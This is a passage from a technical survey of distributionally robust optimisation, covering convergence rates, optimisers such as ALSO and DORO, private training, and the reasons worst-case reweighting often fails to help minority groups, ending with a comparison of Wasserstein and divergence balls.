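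Both classifiers minimised the same chi-squared objective, so these figures compare two optimisers and do not show whether DRO does better than ERM. They also do not test the theorem under its own assumptions, because ResNet-18's ReLU activations make its loss non-smooth, and the gradient of that loss can grow without limit as the weights grow.

### Tracing the difficulty to one variable

The bounds above treat $\theta$ and $\eta$ as one long vector. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse them separately and find that only the slope in $\eta$ matters. With $\eta$ again measured in units of $G$, they prove

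$$\|\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\eta)-\nabla_\theta F(\theta',\eta)\|\;\le\;\Big(L_0+\frac LG|\nabla_\eta F(\theta,\eta)|\Big)\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The proof of the lemma gives $L_0=L+G^2M/\lambda$, although the statement of the lemma has $G+G^2M/\lambda$. $F$ is smooth in $\eta$ in the ordinary sense, with constant $G^2M/\lambda$, and the noise in the gradient for $\eta$ has bounded variance. The noise in the gradient for $\theta$ grows only with $|\nabla_\eta F|$.

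This result explains the quartic example. At the best $\eta$, the slope in $\eta$ is zero, so the extra curvature disappears. Carmon and Hausler showed that the best $\eta$ never moves by more than the largest change in any loss. Together, these facts imply that $\Psi$ is smooth in the ordinary sense, with a constant of at most $L+2G^2M/\lambda$. Under the assumptions of Jin and colleagues, only the dual form can have unbounded curvature, and only where $\eta$ is far from its best value, although they say that $\Psi$ may have it too.

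Because $\eta$ is easy to optimise, simple algorithms are enough. When full gradients are available, gradient descent that alternates between $\eta$ and $\theta$ converges in order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps. The proof bounds $|\nabla_\eta F|^2$ by a constant times the gap between $F$ and its minimum. Each step lowers $F$, so $|\nabla_\eta F|$ stays below a limit set by the starting point, and this also limits the curvature in $\theta$ along the whole path.

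The stochastic version draws one batch to update $\eta$ and a fresh batch to update $\theta$. It clips the update of $\theta$, shortening any step longer than a fixed limit. It takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps with batches of order $\epsilon^{-2}$, so it uses order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples in total, which matches the earlier result.

A second algorithm lowers the total to $\epsilon^{-3}$ by variance reduction. It computes an accurate gradient from a large batch about once every $1/\epsilon$ steps. In between, it uses small batches to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the previous step. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the total falls from order $10^8$ to order $10^6$. The general lower bound of $\epsilon^{-4}$ does not apply because the algorithm evaluates the same examples at two successive models, where their gradients are similar.

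There is little evidence that this helps with neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' main experiment fitted a linear model with 34 features to 2,000 records of life expectancy, with a non-convex term added to the loss. Both stochastic algorithms did better than plain SGD and normalised SGD with momentum. But *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* points out that variance reduction usually works poorly in deep learning, because data augmentation and batch normalisation mean the loss is no longer a fixed sum over examples.

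The choice of divergence is also narrower than Zhang and colleagues suggest. For $k>1$, chi-squared ($k=2$) is the only member of the Cressie–Read family with a smooth conjugate, although they list the whole family as having one. The second derivative of the conjugate grows without limit when $k$ is between 1 and 2, and becomes infinite at the threshold when $k$ is above 2.

### A hard radius

With a hard radius, $\lambda$ is also a variable, and the dual form loses its smoothness as $\lambda$ approaches zero. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* handles this case for Cressie–Read divergences with $k$ between 1 and 2, including chi-squared. It requires bounded losses, which, together with a lower limit on $\lambda$, also bounds the conjugate's second derivative.

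The method keeps $\lambda$ at or above $\lambda_0=\epsilon/(8\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the radius. This is equivalent to adding a small penalty while keeping the hard limit, and it changes the worst-case loss by at most $2\lambda_0\rho=\epsilon/4$.

Each iteration takes an SGD step in $\theta$ and then updates $\lambda$ and $\eta$ by the Frank–Wolfe method. The two multipliers lie in a rectangle, and the dual objective is convex in them even when the loss is not convex in $\theta$. Frank–Wolfe finds the corner of the rectangle where a linear approximation of the objective is lowest and moves part of the way towards it. At the final model, the objective has a small gradient in $\theta$, which is all that penalised methods guarantee. Its value is also within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any choice of multipliers gives for that model.

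The complexity is of order $\epsilon^{-3k_*-5}$, with $k_*=k/(k-1)$ as before, which gives $\epsilon^{-11}$ for chi-squared and $\epsilon^{-14}$ for $k=1.5$. Even at $\epsilon=0.1$, the chi-squared complexity is $10^{11}$ gradient evaluations, ignoring constants. The exponent is large mostly because of the lower limit $\lambda_0$ on $\lambda$, since the curvature of the dual form grows like $\lambda_0^{-3}$ for chi-squared. For smoothed CVaR with a hard radius, the order is $\epsilon^{-9}$.

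The conference version of *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* gave better rates, such as $\epsilon^{-7}$ for smoothed CVaR, but its proof left out the sampling noise in the multiplier gradients. Including this noise requires larger batches, and the corrected rate is no better than a general projected-gradient method's. In the experiments, the paper's method still converged faster than projected gradients.

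These experiments included ERM, unlike the ResNet-18 tests. They used AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with the same class sizes as before. The results come from four repetitions.

| Method | Worst class | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.1% | 72.9% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 49.5% | 72.7% |
| Chi-squared hard radius | 49.4% | 73.5% |

DRO raised accuracy in the worst class by a little over two percentage points. This gain is modest, since the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.6 points for a class with 1,000 test images. These runs used a fixed lower limit of 0.1 on $\lambda$ as a practical choice, although the theory requires the limit to shrink with the target accuracy.

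### An optimiser built like Adam

Most practitioners train neural networks with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and use them to set that parameter's step. Jin and colleagues noted that normalised momentum resembles Adam. ALSO, the optimiser in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, updates the model with a step of Adam itself. It also keeps an explicit set of weights, with a KL penalty for moving them away from their starting values.

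ALSO can weight individual examples or whole groups, such as classes. After each batch, it multiplies these weights by exponentials of the observed losses and renormalises them. The model and weight updates both use an "optimistic" gradient, which is the current gradient plus its change since the previous step. This damps the cycling that can occur when the model and the weights are updated in response to each other.

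Changing the example weights gradually also has a practical benefit. Early in training, an ordinary example may have a high loss only because the network has not learned it yet. An algorithm that jumps straight to the worst-case weights would treat such examples as hard.

For smooth non-convex losses, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge in order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps with batches of order $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the gradient noise. The total number of sampled gradients is therefore of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ if $\sigma^2$ is treated as a constant. However, when each of the $N$ examples has its own weight, the paper's bound on $\sigma^2$ grows like $N^2$, so the theoretical batch would be far larger than the data set. The guarantee is more informative when the weights apply to a small number of groups.

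The largest experiment used 14 tabular data sets with properties such as class imbalance or a shift between training and test data. Each method trained the same type of network 15 times per data set. ALSO, which gave every example its own weight, had the best mean result on 11 of the 14 data sets and did better than AdamW with uniform weights (ERM) on all 14.

Most of the gains were small. On the eight regression tasks, ALSO reduced the error by 2.3% for California house prices, 1.8% for weather, and less than 0.5% for the other six. On the six classification tasks, it raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.017 for one data set, 0.005 for another, and about 0.001 or less for the other four. These are averages over the test data, so they do not show how the worst-served groups fared.

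DRAGO, whose guarantees cover only convex losses, was the best method on one data set but much worse than AdamW on several others. On the California data, its error was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for AdamW and 0.45 for ALSO.

Another test of ALSO used deliberately imbalanced data. ResNet-18 had to separate two halves of CIFAR-10 after most training images had been removed from one half. Over 20 runs, ALSO had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Its lead was clearest when one half had at least 30 times as many images as the other.

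### Assumptions and rates compared

Training the example weights alongside the model is a minimax problem, so recent results for general minimax problems can also apply to DRO. In *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, Gao and Liu (2026) update the model with normalised momentum and the maximisation variable with ordinary gradient ascent. Their method works under generalised smoothness and needs only a constant batch size. It requires the objective to be strongly concave in the maximisation variable, which a chi-squared penalty on the example weights ensures.

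Gao and Liu's bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and grows like $\log(1/(\epsilon\delta))$ as $\delta$ shrinks, whereas an earlier bound grew like $\delta^{-4}$. At $\delta=\epsilon=0.01$, these factors are about 9 and $10^8$. Gao and Liu's guarantee for the average gradient is weaker and corresponds to order $\epsilon^{-7}$.

All the methods below assume that the training objective is smooth, at least in the generalised sense. The rates omit logarithms and most constants.

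| Method | Objective | Other main assumptions | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised SGD with momentum | Penalty, smooth conjugate | Bounded slope and loss variance | $\lambda^{-3}\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Plain SGD | Smoothed CVaR with penalty | Bounded slope | $\alpha^{-3}\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Alternating SGD with clipping | Penalty, smooth conjugate | Bounded slope and loss variance | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
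| The same with variance reduction | Penalty, smooth conjugate | Bounded slope and loss variance | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| SGD with Frank–Wolfe | Hard radius, $1<k\le2$ | Bounded slope and loss | $\epsilon^{-3k_*-5}$ |
| ALSO | KL penalty on weights | Bounded slope and gradient noise | $\epsilon^{-4}$, growing with $N$ for individual weights |
| Normalised descent with ascent | General minimax | Strong concavity, bounded noise | $\epsilon^{-4}$, with high probability |

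None of these rates applies to test accuracy. A network at a stationary point of the training objective can still perform poorly on new data, especially when it fits every training example.

### Training with differential privacy

Groups that fare poorly under a model trained to minimize average loss may also need their data kept private. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. With a privacy budget $b$, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^b$, apart from a small failure probability. Algorithms achieve this by clipping gradients and adding random noise.

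*Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends variance-reduced DRO to private training for penalised objectives with bounded losses. For a model with $d$ parameters, it guarantees a gradient norm of order $\big(\sqrt d/(Nb)\big)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known rate for private ERM. With a million parameters and $b=1$, this expression is about 0.01 for a million examples and 0.2 for 10,000.

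On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 0.5, the two proposed algorithms reached accuracies of 56.3% and 53.8%. The better of two earlier private methods reached 43.1%, and a non-private method reached 67.6%.

Xu and colleagues' own privacy test casts doubt on whether their implementation delivers the guarantee. An attacker tried to tell training images from unseen ones, and they measured its success by the probability that it ranked a random training image above a random unseen one. At a privacy budget of 0.1, this probability should be at most about 0.53 if both kinds of image come from the same distribution, but the measured values were 0.97 and 0.82. The training set was imbalanced and the test set was not, which may have helped the attacker.

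## Where worst-case reweighting fails

A model can minimise the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball and still perform no better on minority groups than an ERM model. There are four main reasons: a classifier's error rate does not depend on which examples it gets wrong, large networks can fit every training example, mislabelled examples receive extra weight, and the ball contains many reweightings that match no real group.

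### Error rates do not show who bears the errors

Users usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the average of a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that for this loss, the worst-case error over any f-divergence ball gives the same ranking of classifiers as the ordinary error rate, until the worst-case error reaches 1.

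For chi-squared, this follows from the variance formula. A classifier with error rate $e$ has a mean loss of $e$ and a variance of $e(1-e)$, so its worst-case error is

$$e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}.$$

The formula holds as long as the correctly classified examples have nonnegative weight, which requires $e\le1/(1+2\rho)$. At that limit the worst-case error is 1, and it stays there for higher $e$ because the adversary can put all the weight on mistakes. Below the limit, the worst-case error rises with $e$ because the expression is concave and its slope at the limit is positive, at $\rho+\frac12$. At $\rho=0.5$, error rates of 5% and 10% become worst-case errors of 26.8% and 40%.

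This formula depends only on the total number of mistakes. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 10% of everyone, while classifier B is never wrong on the majority but is wrong on 90% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. B's overall error is 9% and its worst-case error is 37.6%, so B ranks above A. A larger radius does not help. At $\rho=4.5$, every classifier with an error rate of 10% or more has a worst-case error of 1, so the measure cannot rank them. Choosing training settings by worst-case error therefore selects those with the lowest ordinary error.

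Training uses a continuous loss, such as the logistic loss, and with such a loss the two objectives can rank models differently. In the ten-example data, the first model had the lower mean loss and the second had the lower worst-case loss. But models with different losses can still predict the same labels. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO predicts the same labels as ERM on every input to which the adversary gives nonzero weight, provided the population is known and the model can choose its prediction for each input separately.

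DRO can make the model less confident, but it cannot change the predicted label. Suppose that 70% of the examples at some input have label 1. The prediction would switch to label 0 only if the adversary gave label 0 most of the weight at that input. But once the model predicts label 0, the examples with label 1 have the higher loss. The adversary then multiplies their weight by at least as large a factor as it applies to the label 0 examples, so label 1 keeps its majority.

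A restricted model, such as a linear classifier, cannot fit each prediction separately. Moving its boundary to help one group changes the predictions for others, so the weights on training examples can affect its predicted labels. This is how DRO could reduce errors on typed digits in Duchi and Namkoong's experiment.

Hu and colleagues show that at a DRO solution, each example's weight is a non-decreasing function of its loss, so the weighted gradients are the gradients of a steeper loss. With a KL penalty of $\lambda=1$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the given label, DRO is exactly ERM with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. A mistake with a margin of $-5$ has a logistic loss of about 5 and an exponential loss of about 148. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still targets the best classifier on the training distribution and is only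 more sensitive to outliers. Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because a steeper loss can move a restricted model's decision boundary, for better or worse. In regression, users often care about the same loss that they train on, so a lower worst-case loss is a real gain.

Their remedy is to let the adversary change only the shares of groups that the user specifies, such as classes or places where the data were collected. The adversary must reweight all members of a group by the same factor. For a small enough chi-squared radius, the worst-case error is then the overall error plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. At $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case error is 10% for classifier A and 36% for classifier B, so A now ranks first.

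Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight data sets with a KL radius of 0.5. Compared with ERM, DRO over individual examples had a higher ordinary error on all eight and a higher error under the worst change in class shares on five. DRO over classes had the lowest error under that change on seven. On the letter recognition data, for instance, it cut this error from 36.6% under ERM to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

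### When the network fits every example

If a network's loss is zero on every training example, its weighted average loss is zero for any weights. An ERM model that fits the data perfectly is therefore also optimal for DRO, even if it performs badly on new examples from a minority group.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. It uses known group labels and lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups, with no limit on the divergence. The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

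Each of the three tasks contained a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

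With standard settings, ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data. For the tuned versions, Sagawa and colleagues searched over regularisation strength and training length.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
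| ERM, tuned | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for each group, tuned | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The paper describes group DRO as no better than ERM under standard settings, although it reports a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. On the other two tasks the difference is less than one point.

Regularisation helps because it prevents the model from fitting every training example, so the weights affect which errors remain. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared norm of the parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0. Training accuracy on the worst group then fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. Test accuracy on that group was 21.3% with ERM and 84.6% with group DRO. This comparison overstates group DRO's advantage, because the higher penalty made ERM much worse. The tuned results are fairer, and they also show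 that equal group weights achieve most of the gain on the two image tasks.

The right form of regularisation depends on the model. Stopping training early helped the language model used for MultiNLI, but a stronger penalty did not. Small groups also need more weight in training than large ones, because their training loss predicts their test loss less accurately. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a tuned constant, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

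*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2022) extends the problem to a broad class of reweighting methods, including those whose weights change during training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so training can only add combinations of these vectors to the starting parameters. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all the labels.

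For example, suppose training starts at zero and uses two examples, with features $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and labels 1 and 2. No step changes the third parameter, so every method that reaches zero loss ends at $(1,2,0)$, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there.

To prove that the loss reaches zero, Zhai and colleagues assume that every weight converges to a positive value. A penalised adversary fits this assumption because its weights return to uniform as the losses vanish. With a hard radius, chi-squared and CVaR adversaries may keep giving some examples zero weight, so the proof does not automatically cover them. If the squared loss reaches zero anyway, the final linear model is still the same.

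The result also holds approximately for very wide networks trained with squared loss. For a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one with the largest minimum margin, regardless of the example weights.

Weak regularisation does not change this. For a wide network with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularised training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the network widens. Regularisation must therefore leave a noticeable training loss to change the predictions much.

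A different loss function can also restore the effect of the weights. Multiplying $e^{-m}$ by 10 is the same as reducing the margin $m$ by 2.3, which becomes negligible as margins grow, whereas multiplying $1/m$ by 10 is the same as dividing the margin by 10, which matters at any size. Zhai and colleagues cite work that uses losses with slowly decaying tails like $1/m$, and also suggest pretraining on larger data sets.

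Their theory describes training that continues indefinitely, while more recent work examines the earlier stages. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under ERM, the network learned to separate the two large classes by step 40, but the two small ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, ERM takes about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as long to separate the small classes as the large ones. Suitable weights remove most of this delay, but training reaches the same solution with or without them.

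Other recent experiments also suggest that reweighting needs regularisation or a limited model to be effective. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that example weights affected predictions on CIFAR-10 early in training, but the effect then faded, and a penalty on parameter size restored part of it. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies group reweighting to the language model Llama-3.2-3B and finds that it works best with strong regularisation. Without regularisation, the model can use the extra weight to memorise the hard groups. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained, where the weights can still matter because there are far fewer parameters to fit.

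### Mislabelled examples gain weight

A good model has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so a worst-case adversary gives that example more weight. Suppose the input fully determines a binary label, but 1% of the training labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A model that cannot memorise individual examples gives the true label the same probability $p$ everywhere. Its loss is $-\log p$ on correctly labelled examples and $-\log(1-p)$ on mislabelled ones.

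ERM chooses $p=0.99$. If the adversary can raise the weight of the mislabelled examples to $q<1/2$, the best choice is $p=1-q$. The table applies this formula to the ambiguity sets compared earlier, each just large enough to cover a group that makes up 10% of the population.

| Objective | Largest weight on the mislabelled 1% | Probability given to the true label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.01 | 0.99 |
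| CVaR, level 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chi-squared, radius 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| KL, radius 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

If even 1% of the labels are wrong, the model's best response under KL is to give both labels equal probability. Correctly labelled and mislabelled examples then have the same loss, so reweighting doesn't change the average loss, but the model has learned nothing.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this sensitivity in COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower accuracy than ERM and fluctuated widely during training. Zhai and colleagues then repeatedly trained an ERM model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, until 1,000 were gone. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. The removed examples probably included some that were valid but difficult, so this test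 alone does not prove that bad data caused the problem. Stronger evidence came when the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which affected ERM only slightly but made both DRO methods much worse.

Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), ignores a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data at each step:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and sort them by loss.
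2. Discard the $\varepsilon n$ examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Compute the worst-case weights for the rest and take a gradient step.

A discarded example can return in a later batch, since the ranking changes as the model learns. Because of the rounding, $\varepsilon=0.005$ has no effect on batches of fewer than 200 examples.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the losses on clean data have a bounded fourth moment, the DORO solution's CVaR on clean data exceeds the best possible value by at most order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. For the chi-squared objective, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 0.03 and 0.32. No method can improve on either rate, so a chi-squared objective is inherently harder to protect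 from outliers.

The chi-squared experiments also used a larger radius than necessary. To cover a group with share $\alpha$, Zhai and colleagues set $\rho=\frac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$. For a 10% group this gives 40.5, although 4.5 is enough. The larger radius lets the adversary put 91% of the weight on 1% of the data, compared with 31% at a radius of 4.5. Part of the instability of chi-squared DRO in these tests may therefore come from the radius.

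DORO raised average worst-group accuracy above that of the corresponding DRO method on all three data sets tested. On CelebA, it raised CVaR's average from 66.4% to 72.2%. Training also became steadier, though still less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the model performs poorly on a real group, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so discarding the 1% of examples with the highest loss could remove all of them. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy was highest when the fraction discarded, $\varepsilon$, was 0.005, and it fell at larger values. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so even the best setting could discard more than half of it.

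Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to select their models, and they found no satisfactory way to do so without them. Their bound on worst-group loss does not solve this problem. It includes the term $3\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}/\alpha$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss, $\varepsilon$ is the share of outliers, and $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. For $\alpha=0.008$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, this term is about $27\sigma$, which is too large to be useful. It is small only if $\varepsilon$ is far below $\alpha^2$.

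Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, also object that the DORO guarantees apply to an exact minimiser, with no proof that the algorithm finds one or comes close. They recommend treating outliers in the training data separately from later changes in the population. They say a method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning if the population does not change, and to ordinary DRO if the data are clean. Their method uses a Wasserstein ball because they expect an f-divergence ball to amplify the outliers.

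Other researchers have also used filtering. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar step to a Bayesian form of DRO. Its convergence result assumes that filtering eventually removes the outliers' influence. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses both subpopulation shift and outliers, without group labels, in models that predict the time until an event.

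### Subpopulations that nobody would name

Even when the labels are accurate, the ball contains groups whose members have only bad luck in common. If a treatment works for half of a set of identical patients, the adversary can select only those for whom it failed. No hospital will serve such a population, because nobody can identify these patients in advance.

DRO can give no weight to a group that needs help. Suppose 90% of the examples have a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, purely by chance, and a minority of 10% always has a loss of 0.8. CVaR at level 0.1 is 1, because the adversary puts all the weight on majority examples that happen to have a loss of 1. If a better model cut the minority's loss to 0.2, the CVaR would still be 1.

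Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, limit the adversary to changes in the distribution of the inputs $X$, also called covariates. The distribution of the outcome $Y$ for each input stays fixed. The adversary must therefore give the same likelihood ratio to all examples with the same input, and their average loss replaces their individual losses:

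$$\min_\eta\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_X\Big[\big(\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big].$$

If the inputs in the example identify the minority, the worst-case loss is now 0.8, and the better model reduces it to 0.5. The restriction also removes the effect of purely random label errors. In the earlier example with 1% of labels wrong, every input has the same average loss, so reweighting the inputs changes nothing and $p$ stays at 0.99. Label errors concentrated on particular inputs could still receive extra weight.

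Duchi and colleagues illustrate the method with a regression line through the origin. The outcome is $|X|$, plus random noise for the 85% of examples with positive $X$. ERM gives a slope of 1, which fits the majority but gives the minority an average absolute error of 1. Ordinary CVaR concentrates on noisy examples from the majority and does not produce a line that fits both groups. The covariate-only version gives a slope near 0. At a slope of exactly 0, the minority's average error falls to 0.5 and the majority's rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

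Most data sets contain only one outcome for each input, so the average loss at that input is unknown. If several people can label each example, their labels provide a direct estimate. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the average loss changes smoothly with the input and require the adversary's weights to do the same. A high-loss example then has little influence if its neighbours have low losses, while a cluster of high-loss examples still receives extra weight. The method approaches ERM as the required smoothness increases and ordinary DRO as the requirement disappears.

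This approach needs much more computation and, in the worst case, much more data. The dual form has a variable for every pair of examples, so a million examples require $10^{12}$ variables. With $d$ input features and $N$ examples, the best guaranteed error falls only as $N^{-1/(d+1)}$. At $d=10$, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

The method performed much better than this in simulations based on the regression example. With 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, it had lower losses on the worst 5% of inputs than both ERM and ordinary DRO. However, Duchi and colleagues tuned the smoothness on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 repeated outcomes each, and such data is available in few real applications.

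The restriction to covariates can also exclude groups that matter. Two groups of defendants might have the same recorded features but reoffend at different rates because of income, which the data set does not record. A change in the groups' shares would then change the distribution of outcomes for a given input, which the covariate-only set does not allow. To cover such cases, Duchi and colleagues add a parameter that bounds how much unrecorded variables can change the average loss at any input. The right bound depends on these unmeasured variables. When the bound is zero, the adversary can use only the covariates, and as it grows, the method approaches ordinary DRO.

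Recent work starts from known groups and gives the adversary slightly more freedom. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) criticises group DRO for treating each group as a fixed distribution, and reports higher worst-group performance when the data also shift within groups, with or without group labels in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* allows changes between and within groups. Its experiments use images with labelled features that reveal the shifts within groups, and such labels are harder to obtain for text.

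## Wasserstein balls compared with divergence balls

A Wasserstein adversary moves training examples instead of reweighting them, and the ball's radius limits how far it can move them on average. Wasserstein and f-divergence balls therefore cover different kinds of distribution shift, and training against them raises different computational problems.

### Moving examples at a cost

Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each point of one distribution to each point of another, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total cost of any such plan. If $c$ is ordinary distance, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $w$ around the training data lets the adversary move every example by $w$, or one example in a hundred by $100w$.

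As with f-divergences, charging a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost lets the adversary treat each example separately, which gives the dual form:

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le w}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda w+\frac1N\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum replaces each training loss with the highest loss, net of transport cost, that the adversary can reach by moving that example. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states this result for continuous losses and transport costs.

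Finding the inner maximum can be hard. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that the worst-case loss can be computed by solving a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. For piecewise linear losses and some common distances, the program is linear, and its size grows with the number of examples and pieces. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation and could not guarantee finding the worst case.

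The transport cost must grow at least as fast as the loss, or the worst-case expected loss can be infinite. Suppose the only training example is at 0, the loss is $z^2$, the cost is distance and the budget is $w$. Moving a share $w/a$ of the probability to the point $a$ uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $wa$, which grows without limit as $a$ increases. Using squared distance as the cost prevents this.

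### A penalty on steepness

The dual has a simple solution if the cost is distance, the loss is convex in the data and points can move anywhere. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ be the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data point moves. If $\lambda$ is below this rate, moving far enough in the steepest direction gains more than it costs, and the inner maximum is infinite. If $\lambda$ is at or above it, no move is worth its cost. The best $\lambda$ is therefore $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$, and the worst-case loss is

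$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell(\theta;z_i)+w\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta).$$

For a linear classifier with logistic or hinge loss and fixed labels, the Lipschitz constant is a norm of the parameter vector, so Wasserstein DRO is the same as ERM with a norm penalty. The distance determines the norm. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm, while measuring a move by the largest change in any one feature gives the sum of the parameters' absolute values, as in the lasso. For $\theta=(3,4)$ and $w=0.1$, the two penalties are 0.5 and 0.7.

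A small chi-squared ball instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) draws the same contrast. The chi-squared penalty depends on how much the losses vary across the training examples, whereas the Wasserstein penalty depends on how quickly the loss changes with the input. When a model fits every training example perfectly, reweighting the examples therefore has no effect, but the Wasserstein penalty can still affect the model.

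Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the Lipschitz constant is the same for every model, the radius doesn't affect which model is best. This can leave a minority unprotected. Suppose one estimate $\theta$ must serve two groups, one with 90% of the population and outcome 0, the other with 10% and outcome 1. With absolute error as the loss, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every $\theta$. Wasserstein-1 DRO therefore returns the median, 0, at every radius, and the minority's loss stays at 1. CVaR at level 0.1 returns 0.5.

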